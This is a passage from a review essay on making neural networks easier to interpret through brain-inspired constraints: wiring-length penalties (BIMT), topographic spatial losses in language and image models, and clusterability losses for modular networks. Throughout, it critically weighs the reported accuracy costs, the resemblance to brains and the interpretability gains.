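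Here is an example with two ReLU units, P on the left ($x = 0$) and Q on the right ($x = 2$), in rows 0.5 apart. Input $a$ is on the left, and input $b$ and the output are on the right. P carries $b$ to the output and Q carries $a$, so the signal from $b$ crosses to the left and back unnecessarily.

| Connection | Weight | Length before | Cost before | Length after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
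| $b$ to P | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| P to output | −2 | 2.5 | 5.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| $a$ to Q | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Q to output | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 10.45 | | 3.05 |

The swap cuts the penalty by 71%, even though one of Q's connections gets longer. The output stays $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.5b) + 0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6a)$ because the order of the terms doesn't affect their sum.

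Gradient descent would have to move between the two arrangements gradually. Halfway, each unit would have a weight of 0.3 from $a$, 0.75 from $b$ and −0.8 to the output. With $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, the network would output −1.2 instead of −3, and with $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ it would output −0.48 instead of 0.24. A less direct route would have the same problem, because the output has a bend at $a = 0$ and another at $b = 0$, and each bend needs its own unit. Two units therefore can't gradually trade roles without making some outputs wrong on the way. A spare unit in a better position could take over gradually, but it contributes nothing until it has both an incoming and an outgoing connection, so the extra wire initially adds more to the penalty than it removes. Training can therefore get stuck with long connections that a swap would remove in one step.

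### Formulas, arithmetic and digits

Liu, Gan and Tegmark first compared BIMT with its components on a small regression problem. L1 alone produced a fairly sparse network with no visible modules. They judged by eye that adding either the distance term or the swaps made the drawing of the network clearer. Adding both produced two parallel modules and a lower loss than L1 alone.

They then trained networks on formulas with known structure. In the first, one output depended only on $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other only on $x_1$ and $x_3$, and the network split into two unconnected halves. In the second, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, and one layer had exactly three active units, one for each square. In the third, the network had to compute the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$, and one layer had a single active unit, which closely followed the quantity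 under the root.

The networks were sparse enough for the researchers to write down what they computed. One of them approximated a square as

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

which gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$. This is about as complete as an explanation of a network can be, although the researchers knew the right answer in advance and could recognise it.

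Liu, Gan and Tegmark describe the effect on performance as no drop or a modest one. That fits the classification tasks better than the formulas:

| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent outputs | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Shared squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| Distance | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
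| Small transformer | Loss | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The loss rose roughly eightfold for the shared squares and elevenfold for the distance formula. Both losses are small in absolute terms. The typical error on the distance formula rose from about 0.01 to about 0.04, for answers between 0 and 2.8. But a fair comparison would still need a dense network with the same loss.

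The modular addition task used sums that wrap around at 59. BIMT produced three separate modules, and in two of them the numbers' representations formed a ring. Researchers had found such rings in ordinary networks, but only through a statistical analysis that combined many units. With BIMT, the rings lined up with individual units, probably because the L1 penalty also applied to the representations.

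Removing one module reduced accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. The researchers compare this to a majority vote that corrects errors, but the numbers don't fit that comparison very well. If each module were usually right by itself, the other two would outvote the missing one and accuracy would stay high. It seems more likely that each module narrows down the answer and the network needs all three to settle it. The accuracy figures show that every module is necessary, but not how the modules combine.

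The exact structure also depended partly on the random starting weights. Adding random noise of about one millionth to these weights noticeably changed the later layers of the trained network, though the modules stayed in mostly the same positions. Other random starting weights led to different numbers of modules. Someone who understood one of these networks would probably recognise the general plan of the next, but would have to work out the details again.

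The permutation task was to combine two reorderings of four objects. The trained network represented each of the 24 possible reorderings with only nine active units, one of which gave the sign (whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps). Mathematicians can represent these reorderings as 3 × 3 matrices, which also have nine entries. Liu, Gan and Tegmark at first present this match as exact agreement with theory, but their appendix reports that the best linear conversion they found between the matrices and the nine units left 56% of the squared activity unexplained. The network's representation was sparser than the matrices, and the researchers could only conjecture what it was.

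They also trained a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Given one example of $y = wx$, it had to apply the same $w$ to a new $x$. After training, it was easy to see which units mattered, but not what each one represented. Several units correlated with $w$, but none determined it alone, and some pairs encoded it jointly in a nonlinear way. Evidently, keeping connections few and short doesn't guarantee one concept per unit.

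For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Liu, Gan and Tegmark arranged each layer as a square, like the image. The network learned to ignore the pixels at the edges, which are always blank, and swapping neurons put the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other. Accuracy fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, which is a third more mistakes. They displayed 38 of the patterns the first layer detected but did not name them, so this result is much weaker evidence of understanding than the formulas.

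### How much the distance term adds

A drawing that looks clear to its makers isn't strong evidence that a network is easy to interpret. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tests whether BIMT also helps an automatic search for circuits. Nainani trained five digit classifiers, each with a different combination of ingredients, and searched them for the units that detect closed circles. The search runs a classifier on an 8 and on a 3, copies one unit's activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far this moves the outputs towards those for the 8. The most influential units form the circuit. Nainani used a similar search with other pairs of digits to look for the units that detect straight lines.

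| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Connections in the circle circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 13.7% |
| L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 4.5% |
| L1 and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 3.7% |
| L1 and distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.8% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 1.4% |

The output gap is the difference between the circuit's output scores and those of the whole network, so a smaller gap means a more accurate circuit. BIMT did best on every measure, but most of the improvement over the dense network came from L1 alone. On straight lines, the gaps for BIMT and L1 were well within each other's margins of error. The distance term helped mainly by making the circuits smaller. BIMT's circle circuit used about a third as many connections as L1's.

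Nainani also reports that BIMT speeds up the search, but only by about 2% (94 seconds instead of 95 for circles). The swaps made training take much longer and use about 50% more memory. He trained each kind of network only once, so the margins of error reflect the choice of test images, not differences between training runs. Results from one classifier of handwritten digits are also weak evidence about language models.

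Nainani also raises the more basic worry that restricting a network to fewer connections might force unrelated concepts into the same units, making its circuits small but hard to interpret. The wiring cost does not prevent this, because it penalises wiring, and two concepts that share a unit can also share some of its wiring.

### What the modules do

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) extended BIMT to agents that learn to play small grid games by trial and error. The agent's network had two layers of 32 units and received the positions of objects relative to the agent. The researchers replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one. Under L1, two weights of 1 incur the same total penalty as one weight of 2. Under $\log(|w|+1)$, the two small weights incur a total penalty of 1.39 and the single large one incurs 1.10, so training more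 strongly favours concentrating the wiring in fewer, larger weights.

As the penalty increased, the networks split into a module for each axis of movement. Soligo and colleagues wrote a program to find the modules automatically, then tested them by setting all the weights in a module to −50, which in effect disabled it. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. In the games with moving obstacles, disabling a module reduced successes but did not raise the share of actions that ended in failure, which suggests that the remaining modules still worked properly. This test is better evidence than a drawing because it could have shown that the prediction about what a module does was wrong.

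The separation was less clean when the penalty was weaker. In one such network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%. By the time the modules appeared, the networks had lost about nine-tenths or more of their parameters, and the agents' success rate had dropped by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games, though by only 0.8% in a game about reaching the right key. Training also took 17% longer.

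The method had one practical success. In the sparse network, the researchers saw that an agent trained to play Pong had strong connections from the input for its opponent's position, because that opponent always followed the ball. The agent would have done badly against an opponent with a different style. The researchers removed that input and retrained the agent with little loss of performance.

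### Layout in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its units' activity back into the network at the next time step, so any unit can in principle influence any other. Such networks often develop groups of units that do similar work even without a penalty on long connections, but the groups have no location. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied BIMT to a recurrent network with 400 units on a 20 × 20 grid. The network learned 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys.

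About 100 units ended up being important, and those with similar functions sat close together. To check whether this clustering was due to chance, the researchers counted how many units had no neighbour from their own group, then shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times and counted again. The BIMT network had far fewer isolated units than the shuffled versions. In networks trained with an L1 penalty or no penalty, the number of isolated units looked no different from chance.

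On the grid, BIMT also gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1. The two were about equal when the units were arranged in a line, and also on a harder set of 84 tasks. The layout therefore sacrificed little or no accuracy or sparsity compared with L1. But the researchers started from the functional groups, and much of the distance term's effect was to gather each group in one place. This fits the suggestion that constraints can change where features are located more than which features a network learns.

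Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues reached a similar result independently in 2023. They gave the units of recurrent networks positions in space and penalised long-range communication. According to *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026), the networks still performed well while becoming sparse and modular and developing a small-world structure, in which tight local clusters are only a few steps apart. Achterberg said in a University of Cambridge news release that the aim was to understand why brains look the way they do, so interpretability was not the main purpose.

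In a follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran and colleagues (2024) describe the connections of such networks as readily interpretable given the known constraints on them. This claim is limited, because knowing about the penalty on long connections explains why a connection is short, but not what information it carries.

*Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (Mészáros, Knight and colleagues, 2025) gives long connections a use by making the distance between two units set the delay of the signal between them. Gradient descent moved the units as well as changing the weights, so the method didn't need swaps. In a network of 128 units that recognised spoken digits, inputs for similar sound frequencies came to connect to nearby units. A stronger penalty on distance made the network more modular, while stronger penalties on the weights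 lowered its accuracy.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* provides the best evidence that geometry makes a network more human-like. Of the recurrent networks in the study, only those with a spatial layout predicted activity in human brain scans not used for fitting. This required the real arrangement of brain regions, not just a generic tendency for nearby units to behave alike. BIMT's positions are arbitrary, so its networks probably wouldn't share this advantage.

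### Obstacles at larger scale

Liu, Gan and Tegmark ran all their experiments on a laptop processor in two hours or less. They said it was unclear whether the method would work on larger problems, and suggested trying it on language models. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no larger replication. The closest follow-up is by Soligo and colleagues, who trained agents with tiny networks.

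The transformer experiment shows why BIMT may be difficult to scale up. In a simple layered network, BIMT can rearrange each layer separately, but in a transformer, the residual stream forces all the layers to share one ordering of its entries. A position that shortens connections in one layer may lengthen them in another, and the conflict gets worse with more layers. Within attention layers, BIMT can only swap units inside the same head, or swap whole heads. Liu, Gan and Tegmark also removed layer normalisation, which rescales activations, because it works against sparsity. This did no harm in a two-layer model, but they had no principled way of handling layer normalisation in larger models.

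Swapping also takes a lot of computation, since each important unit has to try every other place in its layer. Moving units by gradient descent could avoid that search. *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction* (2026) does this by connecting two units only if their learned positions lie within a fixed radius, and the ordinary prediction loss moves them closer together or further apart. Nobody could still read a drawing of a layer with thousands of units, so researchers would need programs to find the modules and interventions to work out what they do.

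## Placing similar units next to each other

A wiring penalty affects the layout of units only indirectly, by penalising long connections. Researchers can also shape the layout directly, by giving each unit a fixed place on a grid and lowering the loss when neighbours respond alike. Most treat this as an easily computed stand-in for short wiring. They mainly want to explain why the surface of the brain has maps, such as patches of cells that respond mostly to faces, so they usually compare their models with brain recordings or human behaviour. These comparisons provide most of the evidence on whether brain-like constraints make networks more human-like.

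### Three ways to build a map

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, trained a 12-layer language model, similar to the smallest GPT-2, on 10 billion tokens of web text. Each attention layer and each MLP in it has 784 outputs, which they placed on a 28 × 28 grid. The spatial loss for layer $k$ is

$$SL_k = \tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{corr}(\mathbf r_k,\mathbf d_k)\big)$$

For each pair of units, $\mathbf r_k$ contains the correlation between their activations across a batch of text, and $\mathbf d_k$ contains 1 divided by the distance between them. The spatial loss is 0 if correlation falls with distance exactly as $\mathbf d_k$ does, and 1 if the pattern is reversed. Training minimises the next-token loss plus 2.5 times the sum of the spatial losses.

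For example, suppose three units, A, B and C, sit in a row, one step apart. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B and between B and C, but only 0.2 between A and C. In the order A, B, C, the two adjacent pairs are the highly correlated ones, so the lists match perfectly and the loss is 0. In the order A, C, B, the correlation between the lists is −0.5 and the loss is 0.75. The units respond to the same things in both orders, so the spatial loss can fall substantially without any change in what the network represents.

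Comparing every pair of units would be slow, so Rathi and colleagues compared only pairs within five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods per layer. They also shuffled the grid positions separately for each layer. Without this, the model satisfied the loss by passing one spatial pattern through all its layers.

Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, compared weights instead of activations. Their TopoLoss arranges a layer's units on a grid and makes one map for each input, showing how strongly each unit weighs that input. It then blurs each map $C_i$ by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, which gives $C_i'$:

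$$\mathcal L_{\text{topo}} = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i\cdot C_i'}{\lVert C_i\rVert\,\lVert C_i'\rVert}$$

Each fraction is a cosine similarity, which is 1 if blurring leaves the pattern unchanged. Blurring mostly preserves a smooth map but destroys the speckled pattern that appears when neighbours have unrelated weights. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus $\tau\mathcal L_{\text{topo}}$, and a larger $\tau$ gives a smoother map.

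Whether units are compared by their weights or their activations affects what a person can conclude from the map. *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) points out that units with similar weights will have correlated activity, but correlated units may respond to different things that happen to occur together. In TopoLM, a unit that responds to doctors could therefore sit beside one that responds to hospitals. TopoLM also maps the mixed outputs of each MLP. Deb and colleagues' language models instead map the MLP's own units, which Arora and colleagues found better for compact explanations.

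Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, added no spatial loss and restricted the connections instead. The amount of information that an attention head carries from one token to another depends on two lists of numbers, the receiving token's query and the sending token's key. An ordinary head multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Topoformer puts both lists on grids and multiplies each entry of the key by the sum of a pool of query entries around the same spot. The full operation is

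$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QMK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V\,W^O_{\text{local}}$$

where $Q$ and $K$ contain the queries and keys, $d_k$ is a scaling constant, and $M$ is a table of zeros and ones that marks which query entries belong to each pool. $V$ holds the information to be carried, and $W^O_{\text{local}}$ is the output step, in which each unit connects only to units near its own position. Pooling makes nearby query entries act together, which favours smooth maps in the queries and keys. The local output step does the same for the values and the layer's output. Binhuraib and colleagues used one attention head per layer, because several heads would have broken the map into separate pieces.

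### What the maps contained and what they cost

TopoLM developed some clusters of units that responded more strongly to verbs and others that responded more strongly to nouns, although its training included no labels for either. Rathi and colleagues measured the clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 when neighbours have very similar values. TopoLM scored 0.48, and a control model trained without the spatial loss scored 0.11. Human brain scans scored 0.96, but each point in a scan averages over many neurons, which makes any map look smoother. Blurring the models' activations to imitate this averaging raised TopoLM's score to 0.81 and the control's to 0.60. Much of the apparent gap between the control and the brain therefore came from the scanner's coarse resolution.

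The clusters also shared some finer structure with the brain. An earlier study of people had found separate responses to nouns and verbs for concrete words such as "goose" and "knit", but not for abstract ones. TopoLM's clustering was likewise much stronger for concrete words (0.80) than for abstract ones (0.23). However, human language areas respond more to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and TopoLM's language clusters did not. The control did not show this difference either, so the cause is probably the transformer and not the map.

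Binhuraib and colleagues trained a 16-layer version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and tested it with eight sets of 76 sentences. They found strong clusters for broad differences in meaning, such as between animate and inanimate things, but only weak ones for grammar. When Rathi and colleagues tested a Topoformer with their own nouns and verbs, its map was smooth, but only about 11% of units reliably distinguished the two. A map can therefore be smooth without showing the distinction a researcher cares about. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the share was low partly because Topoformer has maps only in its attention layers, which mainly track relations between words, while the test items were one or two words long.

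In the TopoNet language models, units clustered by how much of the preceding text influenced them. In some clusters this influence covered a short span and faded quickly, in others it covered a longer span, and a third group fit neither description.

These language models are all small; Deb and colleagues' have about 125 million parameters. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) adapted the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles video, sound and text. After each layer they inserted a square matrix $W_l$, which projects the activations onto a shared sheet, followed by its pseudo-inverse, which converts them back. They fine-tuned the model on 4,364 videos with a spatial loss like TopoLM's, using the original model's captions as targets. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters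 for faces, scenes, voices and several other categories.

| Model | Test | With a map | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | Next-token loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP (choosing the grammatical sentence of a pair) | 71% | 76% |
| TopoLM | GLUE (language tasks after further training) | 68 | 65 |
| Topoformer, 16 layers | GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench (questions about images and sounds) | 43.8% | 43.7% |

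TopoLM's higher loss means it gave the correct next token about 10% less probability, on a geometric average, than the control did. Its error rate on BLiMP was 29%, compared with 24% for the control. Rathi and colleagues suggest that it did better on GLUE because the spatial loss reduced overfitting. Topoformer's control also had a single attention head, and a standard model with several heads scored 78.1, so giving up the extra heads lowered the score almost as much as adding the map did.

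Topo-Omni's lack of any measurable loss in performance is less surprising given that projecting onto the sheet and back cancels out exactly if $W_l$ is invertible. Training can then rearrange the sheet without changing what the rest of the model computes, just as an ordinary network can blend its units without changing its output. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to add a map to a large model, but it doesn't show that a large model could learn from the start under a spatial constraint without losing performance. The clusters for language and reasoning were also only slightly stronger than the control's, which AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute to training the sheet on video and sound instead of text.

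### Whether a brain-like layout improves the match to brains

A brain-like layout did not by itself make these models better at predicting brain activity. Rathi and colleagues used Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks that fits a linear regression from a model's activations to brain recordings of people processing language. TopoLM scored 0.78 and its control 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant. Binhuraib and colleagues scanned five people as they read 1,000 sentences and found that the two strongest patterns shared by brain and model were clearly aligned, whether or not the model was topographic.

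AlKhamissi and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used Topo-Omni and its control to predict how 12 regions of the human visual cortex respond to photographs. The two models differed significantly in only one region, where the control was ahead by 0.004. They also compared the strength of responses to ten kinds of stimulus in matched model and brain regions, and the average correlation was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control. The control had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, and their preferences were about as strong, but the units were scattered over the sheet instead of gathered in patches.

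The layout changed more than the features did, as with the wiring cost in recurrent networks. The regressions ignore the units' positions, so they cannot detect a better layout. Measures such as Moran's I can, but they measure almost exactly what the spatial loss optimizes. The resemblance to the brain in which clusters form is more informative, but it depends on features that the control also appears to have.

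Deb and colleagues report better brain predictions than an earlier topographic model, for example a score of 0.57 against 0.43 for a high-level visual area. But the two models learned from different training objectives, so the comparison can't show whether having a map helped.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to find two apparently new networks in the human prefrontal cortex, one for animals and one for natural landscapes. The evidence for each comes from segments of a single video. They chose the groups of segments using the median response across all units, regardless of position, and they acknowledge that a model without a map could serve the same purpose.

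### Image models and human behaviour

TopoLM's loss derives from an earlier image model by Margalit and colleagues (2024), who placed the units of a convolutional network on two-dimensional sheets and trained nearby units to respond alike. Their model predicted both the responses and the spatial organisation of several areas of the primate visual system. They proposed that one principle, learning something useful while keeping responses smooth across the sheet, could explain both the maps of edge orientation in early visual areas and the patches for categories such as faces in later areas.

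How much accuracy falls depends on the method. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, Deb and colleagues compared their loss with Margalit's, using maps in similar places. Relative to a model without a map, accuracy fell by 3% with their loss and by 6% with Margalit's. With Deb and colleagues' strongest setting, it fell by 25%. Reproducing face and scene patches is a fairly modest test of resemblance to the brain, because the visual cortex is organized in other ways too. For instance, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, found that responses to hands, tools and other objects that people handle overlap along a gradient in the human visual cortex.

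Lu and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that topography can make a network behave more like people. People tend to recognise objects more easily where they usually appear. A convolutional network is unlikely to show this bias because it applies the same feature detectors at every position in an image. Lu and colleagues therefore built networks in which every unit learns its own weights. They added a smoothness loss, which is the average cosine distance between each unit's weights and those of its neighbours below and to the right, multiplied by a strength α. They trained five copies of each network to sort images into 565 categories.

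They then showed 30 people 80 objects from 16 categories. Each object appeared for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen, followed by a pattern that cut visual processing short. They mapped how accuracy varied with position for each category and compared these maps with the networks' maps. They also measured how the maps differed between categories, because a general advantage for the centre of the screen would not affect that comparison.

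| Network | Correlation with human accuracy maps | Correlation with human differences between categories |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Separate weights, no smoothness loss | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| Smoothness loss, α = 1 | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| Smoothness loss, α = 10 | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| Smoothness loss, α = 100 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Estimated maximum, given noise in the human data | 0.869 | 0.667 |

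Lu and colleagues emphasise that their best networks improved on the convolutional one more than threefold on the first measure and ninefold on the second. The middle row of controls shows that, at α = 10, about two-thirds of the gain on the first measure came from letting each position learn its own weights, without a map. On the second measure, the smoothness loss accounted for more than 60% of the gain. So the map seems to have helped, particularly with the biases specific to each kind of object, but all the networks remained far from matching humans.

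Other results show that a brain-like map isn't enough to make a network match people. When Lu and colleagues trained networks without category labels, the networks developed similar maps, but the correlation on the second measure dropped to −0.014. A network trained on images shifted towards one corner also matched people less well. Margalit's models did poorly on the first measure (0.085 with category labels and −0.077 without), but they aren't directly comparable because they had a different architecture and training images.

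The human-like biases came with lower accuracy. The convolutional network classified 43.2% of test images correctly, against 36.0% for the topographic one at α = 10. Nearly all of this drop came from giving up shared detectors, since the network with separate weights and no smoothness loss reached only 36.9%. At α = 10, the smoothness loss lowered by 36% an estimate of the energy the network would use if it were made of neurons. Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness*, also report benefits from making neighbouring units' weights similar.

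### What a map adds for a reader

A map gives people regions they can find, name and interfere with. To test this, AlKhamissi and colleagues calculated the difference between Topo-Omni's average activations for faces and for other categories, then subtracted it from the top 10% of face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images. Face identification fell almost to zero, while the model still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Adding the difference to 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every input. Adding the corresponding differences for other categories had much weaker effects.

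This is the closest thing to a test of whether topography helps people steer a language model, but it does not report the most important comparison, the same intervention on the control, whose selective units were just as strong. The researchers chose the units by their responses, which is equally possible in a model without a map, and they acknowledge that similar ablations work there. The map does clearly place the affected units in a compact patch, as in experiments that stimulate one spot in a brain. This matters a great deal to a neurosurgeon, who cannot reach thousands of scattered cells, but less to someone working on a computer, who can change any set of units at once.

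The experiment also doesn't show that the units in the patch respond only to faces, because subtracting a "face" direction from a group of units can leave most of their other information intact. The patch is a useful label for the group, but a unit's membership in it is weak evidence of how that unit responds. The average selectivity of the face region was d′ = 0.36, where d′ is the gap between the average responses to faces and to other images, in standard deviations. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a face would activate a unit with this selectivity more strongly than another image only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a unit with no preference.

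Binhuraib and colleagues report the same limitation. Topoformer's overall activity was very similar for contrasting kinds of sentence, such as animate and inanimate, and the clusters reflected small deviations from that shared pattern. This overlap was about the same as in models without a map. They describe the interpretability problem as "far from solved" and say that the main dimensions of their map were hard to interpret. They suggest combining topography with methods for extracting features that match single concepts, which would be an attempt to reduce the overlap.

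In Lu and colleagues' topographic networks, the map helped predict which parts of the network were redundant, though not what the important parts computed. Units near the edges of a layer had mostly similar preferences, while those near the centre were more varied. At α = 10, removing the quarter of units in the least varied areas reduced accuracy from 35.9% to 29.1%, whereas removing the quarter in the most varied areas reduced it to 10.2%. In the network without a smoothness loss, variety didn't identify the units that mattered.

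Claims beyond this are mostly untested. Deb and colleagues conclude that topography can improve interpretability, but their experiments measured accuracy, efficiency and similarity to brains. None of these studies tested whether people can explain or predict a model's behaviour better with a map than without one.

Researchers can also get a map without constraining the model. Doshi and Konkle (2023), in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*, fitted a smooth map to the representations of an already trained image network. The map developed regions for faces and scenes, along with a large-scale division by animacy and object size. For someone who only wants an overview of a model's features, fitting a map this way is safer than retraining the model.

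Training with a spatial loss would be worth the cost if it also made the representation simpler, and Deb and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They measured effective dimensionality,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the activity along its $i$-th principal direction. The result is 100 if activity spreads equally over 100 directions, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. Smoother maps went with lower values in both image and language models, while accuracy showed no significant relationship. Their networks also tolerated the removal of small weights better than ordinary ones did, and one language model kept its performance when they shrank it from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters. But a network can have fewer dimensions because neighbouring units duplicate each other, in which case there is less to explain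 overall and each unit may be as polysemantic as before.

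## Training a network to split into modules

A map places similar units together, but they can still influence units anywhere else. Studying a network one part at a time requires parts that hardly affect each other. Penalizing wiring sometimes produces such modules as a by-product, and researchers have also trained networks to form them directly, without giving the units positions.

### How modular ordinary networks are

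Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in ordinary image classifiers. They treated each network as a web of units, joined by edges as strong as the absolute value of the weight, and used a standard algorithm to divide the units into $k$ groups. They scored each division by

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

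where $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total strength of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ adds up the strength of every edge at each of its units. Each fraction is the share of a group's wiring that leads out of it, so a lower score means a more modular network. Sparse or uneven weights can lower the score by accident. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, divided up the shuffled networks in the same way and compared the scores.

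Six large networks trained on ImageNet each did better than about 99% of their shuffled versions. Among smaller networks, those trained with dropout, which silences random units during training, usually beat their shuffled versions, but many others did not.

The difference can be reliable but small. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), divided the neurons of each digit classifier into four groups after removing 90% of the network's weights. The average n-cut was 2.00, compared with 2.04 after shuffling, so 50% of a typical group's wiring led out of it, compared with 51% by chance. Dropout lowered this to 46%. The paper describes the networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

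A task with separable parts did not help much either. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add the labels of two images placed side by side, so that a separate set of units could process each half. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more modular than networks that saw two images of the same class, but their n-cuts were no lower.

In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, the share of a layer's squared weight that stays inside clusters. When they divided an ordinary image classifier into two clusters, it scored about 0.6, and they put chance at 0.5. Chance may be higher, because it is 0.5 only if the clusters are equal in size, which their clustering algorithm doesn't guarantee. If one cluster contained 72% of the units on each side of the layer, random weights would also score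 about 0.6. Pythia-70M, a small language model, scored 0.60 with two clusters but 0.24 with four, where chance is 0.25.

### A loss that separates clusters

Golechha and colleagues call their measure clusterability. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ connects a layer's input units to its output units, and each side has $k$ clusters with matching numbers. Then

$$C = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

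Here is a layer with four inputs (rows), four outputs (columns) and two clusters:

$$W = \left(\begin{array}{cc|cc} 3 & 1 & 0 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 1 & 0\\ \hline 0 & 1 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{array}\right)$$

The squared weights in the top-left and bottom-right blocks add up to 30. The squared weights in the other two blocks, which connect different clusters, add up to 10, so $C = 30/40 = 0.75$. Reducing both between-cluster weights of 2 to 1 raises $C$ to 30/34, or 0.88. Removing both between-cluster weights of 1 subtracts the same total absolute weight but raises $C$ only to 30/38, or 0.79.

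Training minimises the ordinary loss minus $\lambda C$. Because $C$ uses squared weights, it mainly puts pressure on large crossing weights, and this pressure fades as they shrink, unlike that of an L1 penalty. A model can therefore score highly while keeping many weak connections between clusters. After two epochs of fine-tuning with this loss, Pythia-70M scored 0.97 with four clusters. With four equal clusters, three-quarters of the possible connections cross a boundary. If crossing and internal weights have similarly shaped distributions, a typical crossing weight in that model is about a ninth the size of a typical internal one, but crossing weights still make up about a quarter of the total absolute weight.

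The researchers chose the boundaries before training by cutting each layer into equal blocks of consecutive units. In a network that starts from random weights, it doesn't matter which units are grouped together, because they are interchangeable before training. Starting from clusters that the algorithm had found gave no lasting advantage.

### Running one cluster at a time

Golechha and colleagues investigated what the clusters did by running the network with only one cluster active, which tests whether that cluster is sufficient. They also ran it with only one cluster removed, which tests whether that cluster is necessary.

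The results were clearest for a small convolutional network with four clusters, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. A third mainly recognised ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. The researchers suggest it may have learned to detect a pointed front, such as a nose or a beak.

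They also pruned the networks automatically to find the smallest circuit for each category. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the modular one. On handwritten digits, the average difference was about 38%. But a modular layer has few strong connections between clusters, so a circuit has fewer connections to include. A fairer control would be an equally sparse network without modules, particularly since a plain L1 penalty accounted for most of the improvement in Nainani's digit classifiers.

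In the second experiment, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly even though every weight matrix was completely clusterable. Its representations of numbers had nearly the same Fourier structure as those of ordinary networks, so it had probably learned the same algorithm. As with topography, the constraint seems to have changed where the computation happened more than the computation itself, so someone who didn't know about the Fourier method would still have had to discover it.

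The language experiment is harder to interpret. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text while applying the loss to the input weights of every MLP. They then tested each of the model's four clusters alone on samples the model had predicted correctly. About 30% of the samples needed more than one cluster in a non-modular model fine-tuned on the same text, compared with about 1% in the modular model.

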